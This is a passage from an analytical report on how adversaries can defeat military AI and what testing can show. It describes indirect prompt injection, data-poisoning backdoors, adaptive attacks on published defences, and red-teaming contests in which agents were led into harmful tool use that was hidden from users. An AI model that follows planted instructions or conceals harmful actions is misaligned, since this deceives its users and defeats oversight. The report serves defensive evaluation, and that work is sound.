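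The language model then summarizes what the search tool found. If the article is false, a faithful summary will be false too, and an officer who compares the two will find that they match. The summary may also leave out details that would have made a careful reader suspicious, such as an unfamiliar site or a claim that rests on one unnamed resident. Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical naval system that passes both its observations and its own inferences to the next watch without marking which is which. Once "a website reported that the battery is at the port" becomes "the battery is at the port", the relieving officer cannot judge how far to trust the statement. If the system has stored that inference in its memory, deleting the article will not remove it.

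A single planted article is less likely to survive ranking, because software that orders reports by confidence will usually prefer a claim that several sources support. Copies of the article can get round this. If twenty sites copy it, a program that counts web addresses will record twenty sources instead of one. Lawfare describes how AI systems that scrape and summarise the web end up reinforcing a false story once it has saturated fringe outlets.

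Evidence of a different kind is a much better check. A satellite image of the port would show no battery, unless the enemy had also gone to the expense of putting a decoy there. But someone has to request the image, and the naval system that Richard and colleagues describe chooses on its own which sensors to query, based on where it estimates that its picture has gaps. If it classes the battery's position as settled, it may never request the image.

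Finally the commander sees a recommendation to send aircraft over the city, where air defences now appear thin. The commander's judgement is the only remaining check. Commanders are well placed to reject a bad inference from true facts, but this recommendation follows logically from a false fact introduced several steps earlier. Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS, 2026) observes that users may never see the original manipulation, only its later effects in a search result or a model's output. People are also prone to automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) argues that this bias is eroding commanders' judgement. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns of misidentified targets and unintended escalation even where a human formally remains in control.

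Most of these five steps respond to whether a report is relevant and looks normal, so a false report that passes one is more likely to pass the next. If each step stopped half of all false reports independently, only about 3 percent would get through, but with this overlap the share would be higher. An image of the port is valuable because it tests something other than relevance and normal appearance. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026) proposes evaluating people, data, models and interfaces together. A test along those lines could start with a planted report and end with the commander's decision. Unlike a test of the language model alone, it would measure how many false reports get through the whole path.

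### Falsehoods, hidden instructions and altered models

The planted story about the battery does not damage the model. The system works as its makers intended, but from a false document. If someone discovers the lie, the staff can remove the document and correct whatever the system derived from it.

An enemy can use indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions in documents the system retrieves, to make it do something other than what its user asked. A language model receives the user's request and the retrieved documents as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably separates instructions from content. Richard and colleagues explain that retrieved text can therefore act as both data and instruction. Unlike a false report, an injected instruction doesn't have to convince anyone. It could cause the model to leave a true report out of its summary, and the officer would have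 no reason to notice the omission. The danger grows when the model can use tools, because the instruction can then affect what it does as well as what it writes. Developers train models to ignore such instructions, but only an attack by someone who knows the defence shows how well that training works. Most research on these attacks concerns civilian agents, and Richard and colleagues caution that nobody has tested such findings under the conditions of military command.

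Data poisoning changes the model itself, so its effects remain after the planted material is gone. The UK AI Security Institute says almost anyone can create such material, because developers train language models on vast amounts of public text from the internet. In Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), Samuel White of the National University of Singapore calls poisoning mainly a pre-conflict activity. A state that begins only when fighting starts may be too late to influence models already in service. This timing also makes the law of war harder to apply to poisoning.

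Checks on format or type do not reliably catch false reports, embedded instructions or poisoned training data. They test whether an input fits a specification, such as whether an altitude is a number within a sensible range. A field that accepts only numbers keeps out instructions, although the number may still be false. An intelligence report, however, is free text, which is useful because it can contain things nobody specified. A true report, a false one and one containing an instruction can all be well-formed paragraphs in the same file type. With poisoning, the harmful documents entered months earlier through the training data, and the fielded system may later receive only an ordinary-looking phrase that triggers the behaviour it learned from them.

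### The 250-document experiment

Earlier research on poisoning assumed that an attacker controlled a percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. That was fairly reassuring, because large models train on so much text that even a small percentage is a lot of documents. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (word fragments), 0.1 percent is about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment described here.

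Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their percentage of the training data. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. These were meant to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after a certain trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

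The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training data. The team measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 indicated noticeable damage, and the trigger raised it by more than 200.

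Gibberish would make a poor weapon, since any user would notice it, but the researchers chose it because they could measure it without training the model further. They also tried subtler behaviour, teaching one existing model to switch from English to German at a trigger and another to comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most. With the harmful requests, this held even when the team raised the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The poisoned model also scored about as well on standard tests of ability as one without the poison, so anyone relying on those scores would have passed it.

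The figure of 250 supports only limited conclusions. All the models were small by current standards. The team did not test whether a backdoor planted at this early stage survives the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, and earlier studies of that question are inconclusive. It also did not test complex behaviour, such as an agent that takes a harmful action only in certain circumstances. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at rates that depended on how they had planted it. Ginsberg, who cites the experiment, makes the stronger claim that the only fix for such contamination is to retrain the model completely.

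To use a backdoor in war, an enemy would also have to put the trigger in front of the fielded system. That is difficult with a sealed system, but much easier with one that reads the open web. Nobody has publicly shown whether 250 documents, or 250,000, could teach a model to treat reports about a particular brigade as unimportant.

### The Pravda network

The best-studied apparent attempt to feed propaganda to AI systems is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network covers 49 countries through 150 web domains, according to a report by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation (copy in the AI Incident Database). The American Sunlight Project, another group, counted 3.6 million articles published by the network in 2024. Few people seem to read the sites, and The Decoder put one of them at fewer than 1,000 visitors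 a day. The American Sunlight Project suspected that the articles were meant for chatbots, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

NewsGuard asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false stories spread by the Pravda network and found that 33 percent of the answers repeated the falsehoods. Other researchers, writing in Al Jazeera's *Is Russia really 'grooming' Western AI?*, asked their own questions and found false claims in 5 percent of answers. Eight percent of answers referred to Pravda sites, mostly to debunk them. These references clustered around questions that mainstream outlets had barely covered. The researchers concluded that the chatbots used dubious sites because they had little else to go on, a situation known as a data void, and that the Kremlin had not groomed them.

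The choice of questions probably explains part of the gap. NewsGuard based its questions on stories it knew the network had spread, so its figure is closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary user would see. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a later investigation for the research group ISD, looked at which sources chatbots use. Almost one-fifth of answers about the war in Ukraine drew on sources attributed to the Russian state, according to a Wired article quoted by Stephens in *Chatbots Are Pushing Sanctioned Russian Propaganda*. This measure is looser still, since an answer can cite a state outlet without repeating anything false.

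An article in Riddle argues that the 33 percent and 5 percent findings are compatible, because propaganda does best on obscure topics where it has no competition. That seems right, and it makes the sceptics' explanation less reassuring for an army than for a newspaper reader, because most of what a commander wants to know is obscure, such as which bridge is still standing or which unit is in which village. A state at war can also create the information gap that its propaganda fills. Ginsberg notes that Iran shut down its internet during domestic unrest in January 2026, which left fewer sources to compete with official channels.

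The dispute is mostly about what chatbots say when asked about current events, and many of them search the web before answering. Whether the network also affects models through their training is a separate question. Ginsberg cites an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab that found Pravda material in Common Crawl, a public web archive widely used for training. When the auditors prompted a major open-weights model, whose files anyone can download, it reproduced such planted material almost word for word. This is good evidence that propaganda gets into models, but weaker evidence that it changes their answers to neutral questions.

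None of these audits involved a military system, and developers have since replaced most of the chatbots. Armies also have sources that chatbots lack. Krohley (2025) says in *Anchoring Intelligence* that American planners rely on social media and online news mainly to understand civilian populations, follow an adversary's messages and gauge public sentiment. Planted text may therefore mislead a commander about the mood of a city more easily than about the position of a tank, which a satellite or a drone can photograph.

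### Inputs that do not exist yet

To test how a system handles planted text, a tester has to choose which texts to try. This is laborious but possible for a program that reads a fixed set of feeds. An agent runs its own searches, and what it reads at one step influences what it looks for next. If it chooses among ten sources at each of eight steps, it can take 100 million different routes, even if the sources' contents never change. The enemy will also write some of the documents after the test ends.

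Testers can still fix which tools and databases the agent may use, build a simulated set of sources, and plant false reports in it. But the result applies to that simulated set, and Stanley's 24-hour turnaround for new data suggests how quickly the real sources can change.

Agents also make test results harder to interpret. Suppose a tester runs the same exercise with and without jamming to see how jamming affects an agent's recommendations, and the agent responds to the jamming by consulting different sources. If its advice gets worse, Richard and colleagues point out, the tester cannot easily tell whether the jamming or the change of sources was responsible. An ordinary sensor test does not have this problem, because a camera does not switch to another road when fog comes down. The researchers call for repeated trials and deliberate attacks, because one run may differ from the next even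 under the same conditions.

### Operation Quicksilver

Armies planted false reports long before machines could read them. In Operation Quicksilver, before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies invented an army group under General George Patton so that Germany would prepare for an invasion in the wrong place. False radio traffic, dummy landing craft and double agents supported the story. Three researchers at the US Army Cyber Institute compare this with data poisoning in an article for the Modern War Institute. In their analogy, the invented army was the poisoned data, German analysis was the model, and the placement of German defences was the output.

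They also imagine a modern equivalent. An enemy that knows it is under surveillance paints red stars on its armoured vehicles in peacetime, so the other side trains a detector on images in which every such vehicle has a star. When war begins, the enemy removes the stars, and could paint them on civilian vehicles. The enemy would not need access to any computer. The trick would fail if the developers had images from before the stars appeared, or wondered why the enemy had added them.

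Quicksilver's planners misled German analysts much as a false report misleads a model, and in both cases the lie has to suit what the target already expects. The forged order is a looser precedent for injection, which hides instructions in the text a model reads. Staffs authenticate their orders and don't take commands from a newspaper, but a language model may follow commands in any document it is given.

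Automation makes large-scale deception easier. Krohley writes that one system of agents can run thousands of fake accounts, each with its own posting history, where this once took teams of people. An American counter-intelligence official told Defense One that "AI has made deception scalable". Automation can also leave the target less time to reconsider. German commanders had weeks to reconsider where the invasion would come, while Agent Network is meant to offer options within seconds. If many headquarters use the same model, they may also all make the same mistake. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat call this algorithmic monoculture, and argue that it removes the differences in thinking that let people notice what a shared model misses.

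The ability to rehearse a deception may be an even greater advantage. In 1944 the Allies could read some German signals to see whether Berlin believed their false stories, but they could not test a story first on a copy of the German high command. An enemy who suspects that its opponent uses a commercial language model can try many versions of a false report on that model or a similar one, then publish the version that works best. That version may still fail against the military system, which will have different instructions and additional data, but rehearsal is a better guide than the Allies had.

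A staff that uses AI still needs to corroborate what it reads. One good photograph can refute a thousand fake accounts claiming that a battery is at the port. Software can also help the defender by tracing twenty articles back to a single origin faster than an analyst could. It is an open question whether a staff with AI is easier to deceive than one without it, though Quicksilver deceived a German staff that had no AI.

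Krohley wants the Pentagon to use its own agents to detect fabricated material, and to supply its systems with regular, structured reports from soldiers and researchers on the ground. People who can see the port are harder to fool about it than a program that reads the news, but human reports can also be false. In 1944, Germany trusted reports from its spies in Britain, who were working for the British.

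## What does a good test record say about inputs an enemy chooses?

Most of the evidence that a fielded system works, whether it labels photographs or summarises reports, is a record of trials in which it rarely or never failed. This record has an exact statistical meaning, but only for inputs that arise in the same way as the test inputs.

### The rule of three

Suppose a detector labels all 3,000 photographs in a test correctly. Its true failure rate is probably not zero, since a detector that fails once in a million photographs would almost always pass the same test. The tester can still calculate the highest plausible rate. If the detector fails on a fraction p of inputs and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The tester finds the p that makes this chance 5 percent and rules out anything higher. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*,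 a paper about small medical trials, gives the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For more than about 30 trials, this is very close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

After 3,000 clean trials, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent. A tester who always works this way will set the limit too low at most one time in 20. *CORE-RL* (2026), which concerns systems that learn by trial and error, uses the same arithmetic to calculate that about 45 clean runs are enough to show a failure rate below 5 percent with 90 percent confidence. Showing a rate below one in a million with 95 percent confidence takes three million clean trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that for any maximum number of trials, there is a rate of harm so low that a clean result is uninformative about it, however varied the prompts.

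The calculation requires independent trials, and successive frames of one video are not independent. Richard and colleagues warn that when errors are correlated, the usual formulas make the result look more certain than it is. They say this is a particular problem for agents, because a small variation at an early step can change everything that follows.

The test inputs must also come from the same population as the inputs the system receives in use. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) partly relaxes this requirement. Its method limits the probability that the next input will produce a failure nobody has seen before, and it can correct for a known difference between test and use. An army cannot make this correction for an enemy's changes to the inputs because it does not know what they will be, and the enemy may not have chosen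 them when the tests are run.

### Average-case and worst-case failure

Average-case failure is the chance that a system errs on an input drawn from the test distribution, the population of inputs that the testers sampled. Worst-case failure is the chance that, for an input drawn in the same way, some allowed alteration exists that would make the system err. The tester has to spell out which alterations count as allowed, for example any pattern on a panel that covers 1 percent of an aeroplane. In symbols, with x for the input and A for the set of allowed alterations:

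- average-case failure = P(the system errs on x)
- worst-case failure = P(there is an alteration a in A such that the system errs on a(x))

The rule of three limits the average-case failure rate, not the worst-case rate. Suppose two detectors are tested on aeroplanes that each carry a panel with one of a million patterns, picked at random. For each aeroplane, exactly one pattern makes detector A miss it. Detector B misses one aeroplane in a million whatever the pattern, and always finds the rest. Both have an average-case failure rate of one in a million, so counting failures can't distinguish them, however long the test. But an enemy who knows the right patterns can hide every aeroplane from detector A, which makes its worst-case failure rate 100 percent. Detector B's is still one in a million, because changing the pattern doesn't affect which aeroplanes it misses.

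Trained systems can resemble detector A. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes an agent that scored 240 when it played a simple coin-collecting game with a copy of itself. The researchers then trained another player to find the agent's weaknesses, while preventing that player from simply wrecking the game. The agent's score fell to 4.6. It relied on the other player moving clockwise around it, as its training partners always had.

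Average-case results may not even rank systems correctly by how well they hold up against an enemy. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), a study of a card game, agents that were closely matched against each other finished 28 points apart against players trained to exploit them. The study trained only one such player per agent, so the exact gap is uncertain. Still, a buyer who compared the agents by playing them against each other would have seen almost no difference.

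### A tester and an enemy try the same system

If a system fails on 0.05 percent of inputs, or one in 2,000, a tester who runs 3,000 trials has about a 22 percent chance (0.9995^3,000) of seeing no failures. The tester would then correctly report, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent.

If an enemy obtains a copy of the system and tries 10,000 inputs of the same kind, the chance that the system handles all of them correctly is 0.9995^10,000, or about 0.7 percent. The enemy therefore has about a 99.3 percent chance of finding at least one input that makes the system fail. It can then reuse that input to cause a failure whenever it wants, even though the system would fail only once in 2,000 times in ordinary use.

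A longer test would help, but the tester needs about 58 trials, all without a failure, for each trial the enemy can make. This ratio holds for a search of any size if the tester wants 95 percent confidence that the enemy's chance of success is no more than 5 percent. If the enemy can make about 10,000 trials, for example, the failure rate must be about 0.0005 percent or lower, and showing that takes roughly 584,000 clean trials.

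This example assumes that the trials are independent, that the enemy has a copy, and that a failure found on the copy will repeat in the field. Without a copy, the enemy has to search for failures on a substitute model or in battle, which is harder. Failures may also repeat imperfectly, as they did with RAND's printed patches, but even an input that works only half the time raises the failure rate a thousandfold, from 0.05 percent to 50 percent.

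Whether the enemy can use the failures it finds matters more. If only one failure in a hundred has any military value, the chance of finding a useful one in 10,000 tries drops to about 5 percent, and the enemy needs about 600,000 tries to be 95 percent sure of finding one. But the enemy in this example searches blindly, and a guided search like the Dutch team's is much faster.

### The Go experiments

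The clearest demonstration of this kind of search comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, a free Go program, learned by playing against itself. It chooses each move by combining a neural network's evaluations with a search through possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches per move. At 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than the best human players.

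Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. They could run a frozen copy of KataGo's network on any position, but they could not see the numbers inside it. Their program began by playing at random. It played repeatedly against the copy, learned only from its own moves, and used the copy to predict KataGo's replies. Whenever it started to win regularly, the team matched it against a stronger version of KataGo or let KataGo search more.

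The first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search. Training the attack took 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The team then added a rule that prevented the premature pass, and the attack lost all 1,000 games against the repaired version. When they repeated the training against that version, it produced a different attack, which lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring.

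Against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, the ring attack won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games. It still won 72 percent of 50 games at 10 million visits, where KataGo needs more than an hour per move on good home hardware. Training the attacker took about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker was otherwise bad at Go and lost to human amateurs. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning gave almost no warning, typically staying above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

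People could also exploit the weakness without a copy of the program to practise on. A Go expert on the team learned the method from game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that someone else was running. The attacking program transferred poorly to two other strong programs, winning only 6.1 and 3.5 percent of games against them. Years of heavy use by enthusiasts and professionals since 2019 had been a very large benign test of KataGo, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before.

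KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions with the ring attack already under way. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a later network that used little search. After further training against the improved networks, the attacker won 47 percent of 400 games at 4,096 visits of search.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, asked whether better defences would hold. They tested KataGo's continuing practice on ring positions. They also ran a nine-round arms race, in which they retrained KataGo against the latest attacker and then retrained the attacker against KataGo. Finally, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case the original type was to blame. They trained new attackers against each defence, with these results:

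| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023 network) | Induces KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023 network) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions (May 2024 network) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
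| Nine-round arms race | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. FAR.AI, the research institute behind the study, reports in *Beyond the Board* that the attacker in the second row won only 27 percent of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. The attacker that won 81 percent at 512 positions per move won only 4 percent at 4,096. More search time therefore gives a system some protection, but this helps little when military software has to answer within seconds. Tseng and colleagues also found that any one fixed attack is easy to defend against. After the arms race, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games against attackers it had already faced.

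Later work has improved on these defences but has not settled the matter. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined the two types of network and cut the ring attack's estimated chance of success from 70.44 to 23.91 percent. They calculated this from 24 games the earlier attacker had played, so the figure measures how well their network resists an old attack. A new attack trained against it might do better. KataGo is also still improving, with strong new networks released in March and April 2026. Players have since replaced the programs whose win rates appear in the table.

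Go also differs from war, and some of the differences helped the attacker. It had a frozen copy of the defender, as many practice games as its computing power allowed, and a board on which every move repeats exactly. Other differences helped the defender, which was far better at its task than any human and faced an opponent that could only place a stone or pass. These percentages are not estimates of how often a deception would work on a military detector, but they do show that a system can have an excellent average-case record for years even though a moderately funded search would find a way to beat it nearly every time.

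### When one test case stands for many

Software testers can't try every input, so they sort inputs into equivalence classes, sets of inputs that should all make the program behave the same way. One case from each class then stands for the rest. If a program accepts altitudes from 0 to 20,000 metres, a tester might try 10,000 as a typical value, then 0 and 20,000 at the edges, and −1 and 20,001 just outside them. This is sensible because the same lines of code handle 10,000 and 10,001, which testers can confirm by reading the code. Testers judge how thorough their tests were by measuring coverage, such as the share of classes they sampled or the share of the code they ran.

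Neither idea transfers well to a trained network. Almost every image goes through the same calculations, so a single photograph can run all the code and give a meaningless coverage score of 100 percent. Researchers have proposed substitutes, such as counting how many of the network's neurons the tests activate or measuring how far the test inputs differ from the training data, but Richard and colleagues describe these measures as imperfect and hard to interpret. Testers therefore have to define classes in human terms, such as "parked aeroplane, clear weather, small part covered", and the network won't necessarily treat all members of a class alike. The Dutch team's noise patch and its computed patch both fit that description, but only the computed one seriously degraded the network's performance.

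Tests on a few typical inputs from a class are a fair guide to how a network will perform in ordinary use, because weather and chance rarely produce the one input in that class that it handles badly. They are a weaker guide to how it will perform against an opponent, who looks for that input.

The ring positions in Go show how large such a class can be. To a human, the variants that beat KataGo differ only slightly and are about equally easy to defend against. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer lists several ways they vary, such as the size of the ring, the empty spaces it encloses, and whether the stones trapped inside are alive or dead. The number of combinations is enormous. The developer thinks any one attacker will find one or two flaws more or less by accident and then exploit them without discovering the many others. Repairing the flaw an attacker used can therefore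 leave most of the class unrepaired.

Testers also have to decide how much each class should count. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes a method that weights the results for each class by how often a model predicts the class will occur. Suppose that aeroplanes with tyres on their wings make up 0.1 percent of expected images, and that a detector misses half of them and 0.01 percent of the rest. Its weighted failure rate is 0.06 percent. If the enemy then puts tyres on every aeroplane, the failure rate rises to 50 percent. The results for each class are still correct, but the weights are now wrong because the enemy chooses how often each class occurs. Publishing the results for each class would let a commander see the danger, but only if the testers had thought to test aeroplanes with tyres on their wings.

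With agents, it can be hard even to define the classes of input to test. Richard and colleagues imagine a planning agent that proposes to reassign two units. One reassignment would move a maintenance unit between support areas. The other would move a unit protecting the main attack, leaving the attack exposed an hour before it begins. A tester who sorts proposals by type would put both in the class "unit reassignment" and might examine only the harmless one. An enemy who can influence what the agent reads has a strong incentive to steer it towards the harmful one.

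### Would harder test data solve the problem?

A reasonable reply is that these test sets were too easy. Testers could add snow, darkness, tyres, stripes and every published attack. If the test set were broad enough, the average score would account for most of what an enemy might try.

Harder data exposes faults, and training on it can fix them. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an experiment on a network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining the network on successful attacks cut the attacker's success rate from 91.2 to 16.2 percent and lowered the network's ordinary accuracy only from about 96 to 94.5 percent. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that agents trained against varied opponents in a fighting game were generally harder to exploit than one trained in a single-player setting. Tseng and colleagues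 suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might one day protect a Go program completely.

But a harder test still measures an average. If a detector passes 3,000 difficult images without a failure, then by the rule of three it fails on fewer than 0.1 percent of difficult images chosen the same way. That limit may not hold for images an enemy chooses differently.

People are also poor judges of which inputs a network will get wrong. Someone compiling hard Go problems would have had no reason to include the ring positions, because amateurs can handle them. These positions were also rare in KataGo's practice games. *Go has been un-solved*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, estimates that they made up much less than a few tenths of a percent before the developers deliberately added them. A test should include snow and darkness because they will occur in use, but a detector that handles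 both may still fail on an input that looks easy to a person.

An adaptive attacker also responds to the additions. Retraining the quantum network nearly eliminated attacks on its original weak point, but the attacker then found another, which accounted for most of the attacks that still succeeded. In the fighting game, people could still beat the trained agents fairly consistently by staying on the defensive and timing their low kicks.

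Testers who add known attacks to a test must also decide how to score the results. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) ran more than 2,300 attackers against each of several agents. The agent with the best mean and median scores failed catastrophically against some attackers, while a lower-ranked agent had no such failures. An enemy needs only one attacker that works, so the paper recommends looking at the minimum score, or at the average score against the most damaging few percent of attackers. It also found that the best settings for attacking one defence were usually not the best for attacking another. A fixed set of attacks can therefore make a new defence look stronger than it is.

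This limits what a shared benchmark could do for armed forces. Sofia and colleagues propose an open robustness benchmark for European defence software between 2027 and 2029, as part of testing civilian methods under adversarial conditions. It would help buyers compare products and catch carelessly made ones. But suppliers would train their systems on anything public, so a good score would be weaker evidence, and enemies would know which attacks to avoid.

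Harder data can increase the computing an enemy needs to find a successful attack. One of the attackers that Tseng and colleagues trained against the product of their arms race was still winning only 4 percent of games at 4,096 visits after the equivalent of about 1,400 days of computing on a single graphics processor. An army that retrains its detector every few weeks might force an enemy to repeat a search like that each time, and the enemy might not finish before the next update. The detector's score on a fixed test set doesn't show how long the search would take, so somebody has to attempt it to find out.

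## How far can a red team stand in for the enemy?

A red team attempts that search on behalf of its own side. Its main advantage is access. The developer can give the team the model, the training data and the design of every defence, and let it try thousands of inputs and see each result immediately. An enemy without a copy of the system has none of this. Even partial access helps. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured what an AI attacker gains from reading the defending model's written reasoning. Across four Gemini models, the attacker succeeded in between 2 and 12 more scenarios out of 100 when it could read that reasoning.

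A successful attack also gives the developer something specific to fix. The National Academies committee wanted a well-resourced red team with current knowledge of attacks to start work during developmental testing. One reason was that AI systems often contain open-source components, and an enemy may have planted a flaw in them or found one that nobody has published.

Even with the best access to the system, a red team lacks much of what the enemy has. It works for weeks or months on a fixed budget, while a rival state can keep people on the problem for as long as the system is in service. It can imitate a jammer captured in Ukraine, but not one that the enemy is saving for the first night of a war. It has to guess where that war will take place, and so which roads, vehicles and news sites the system will encounter. The developer also repairs the flaws the red team finds before the military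 fields the system, and the enemy can then study the repaired version.

### Twelve published defences

Experiments on language models show how much it can matter who moves last. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, reports attacks on 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which the user, not an outsider, tries to make a model misbehave. Some of the defences add standing instructions, and some train the model on examples of attacks. Others use a second program to screen inputs and outputs, or run a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. Most of the defences' inventors had reported that attacks almost never succeeded.

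The inventors of the 12 defences had mostly tested them with fixed collections of old attacks, or with automated searches that nobody had adjusted to the defence in question. Nasr and colleagues adapted to each defence by trying an attack, using the result to improve it, and repeating. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12. Attacks on one model that its developers had trained to ignore planted instructions succeeded in 2 percent of cases when they came from a fixed set, and in 96 percent when the attacker could adapt.

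The result has limits. When the underlying model was GPT-5 Mini, the team's search software succeeded in 47 to 81 percent of cases, depending on the defence, though the team expected a larger budget to raise those figures. The team also left out designs in which the system fixes its plan before it reads any outside text. Planted text cannot change the plan in these designs, but they suit only some tasks.

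More than 500 people joined a related contest for cash prizes. The contestants and the search software both attacked 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the software succeeded in 69 percent. Three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the software. The crowd had an advantage because it made many independent attempts at each scenario and the software made only one. But a state's red team usually has only a handful of people. The best of the three, working alone, would have reported that about a quarter of the scenarios were secure, though other contestants broke every one of those.

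### Contests against AI agents

In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute invited the public to attack agents that ran on 22 leading language models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 people in 44 simulated settings. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or roughly one in 29, and contestants eventually made every model do each forbidden thing they targeted. Attacks hidden in outside data worked in 27.1 percent of sessions, compared with 5.7 percent for attacks typed directly to the agent, which is a problem for systems that have to read what other people have written.

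A later contest tested only attacks through outside data. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 newer models and 8,648 succeeded. An attack generally counted as a success only if it made the agent do something harmful and left no sign of it in the agent's final answer to the user. Success rates ranged from 8.5 percent against the most vulnerable model to 0.5 percent against the least vulnerable, Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks on Opus 4.5 still succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios.

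The number of successes against each model rose steadily with the number of attempts and did not level off. If the contestants had been using up a few weaknesses, successes should have become rarer. However, the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a contestant who found an attack that worked could reword it and score again. The steady rise is good evidence that the models stayed vulnerable throughout, but it does not show how many separate flaws they had.

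The outcome also depended on who took part. Dziemian and colleagues found five attack templates that worked in at least three scenarios with only small changes. For four of the five, a single person had supplied every example. The broadest template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Without the person who thought of it, the models would have looked safer, and the organisers could not have learned from the remaining data what they had missed.

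Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. By the autumn of 2026, people rarely succeeded against the best models. Kurakin and colleagues report that fewer than 1 percent of the contest attacks they reused worked on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

A buyer could have concluded from this that the problem was nearly solved. The DeepMind team then replaced the human attackers with 16 AI agents that worked in parallel, shared notes and copied each other's best ideas. In each of 100 scenarios, the agents had 320 tries to make the defending model use a tool unrelated to its task.

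The strongest defender was Gemini 4 Argon. Against attacking agents that ran on three weaker Gemini models, it held out in all 100 scenarios for the first 150 tries. By the rule of three, a tester with that record could say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate was below about 3 percent. Agents running on Argon itself broke 13 scenarios in the same number of tries, and 34 after all 320. How secure the same defender appeared depended on how capable the attacker was and how long it kept trying, and attackers will have better models next year.

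These figures don't carry over directly to a fielded system. DeepMind had switched off the separate safeguards that normally surround its models, and the agents mostly tried to trigger harmless tool uses, so a model that would refuse to do damage might still have failed. But three models whose files anyone can download did far worse than Argon. Against the strongest attacker, they withstood 150 tries in 1 to 5 of the 100 scenarios. An army that adapts a downloadable model because it can run it on its own computers may be starting with one that is much easier to attack.

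### Eight Marines and a cardboard box

Good attackers do not always need advanced methods. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells a story from *Four Battlegrounds*, a book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, was testing a detector it had built to warn a squad that people were approaching. A squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the detector so that engineers could train it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach and touch it undetected.

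All eight evaded the detector, which had learned to recognise walking people, because none of them looked like a person walking. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two hid under a cardboard box, and the DARPA official Phil Root recalled that "you could hear them giggling the whole time". Another stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he walked.

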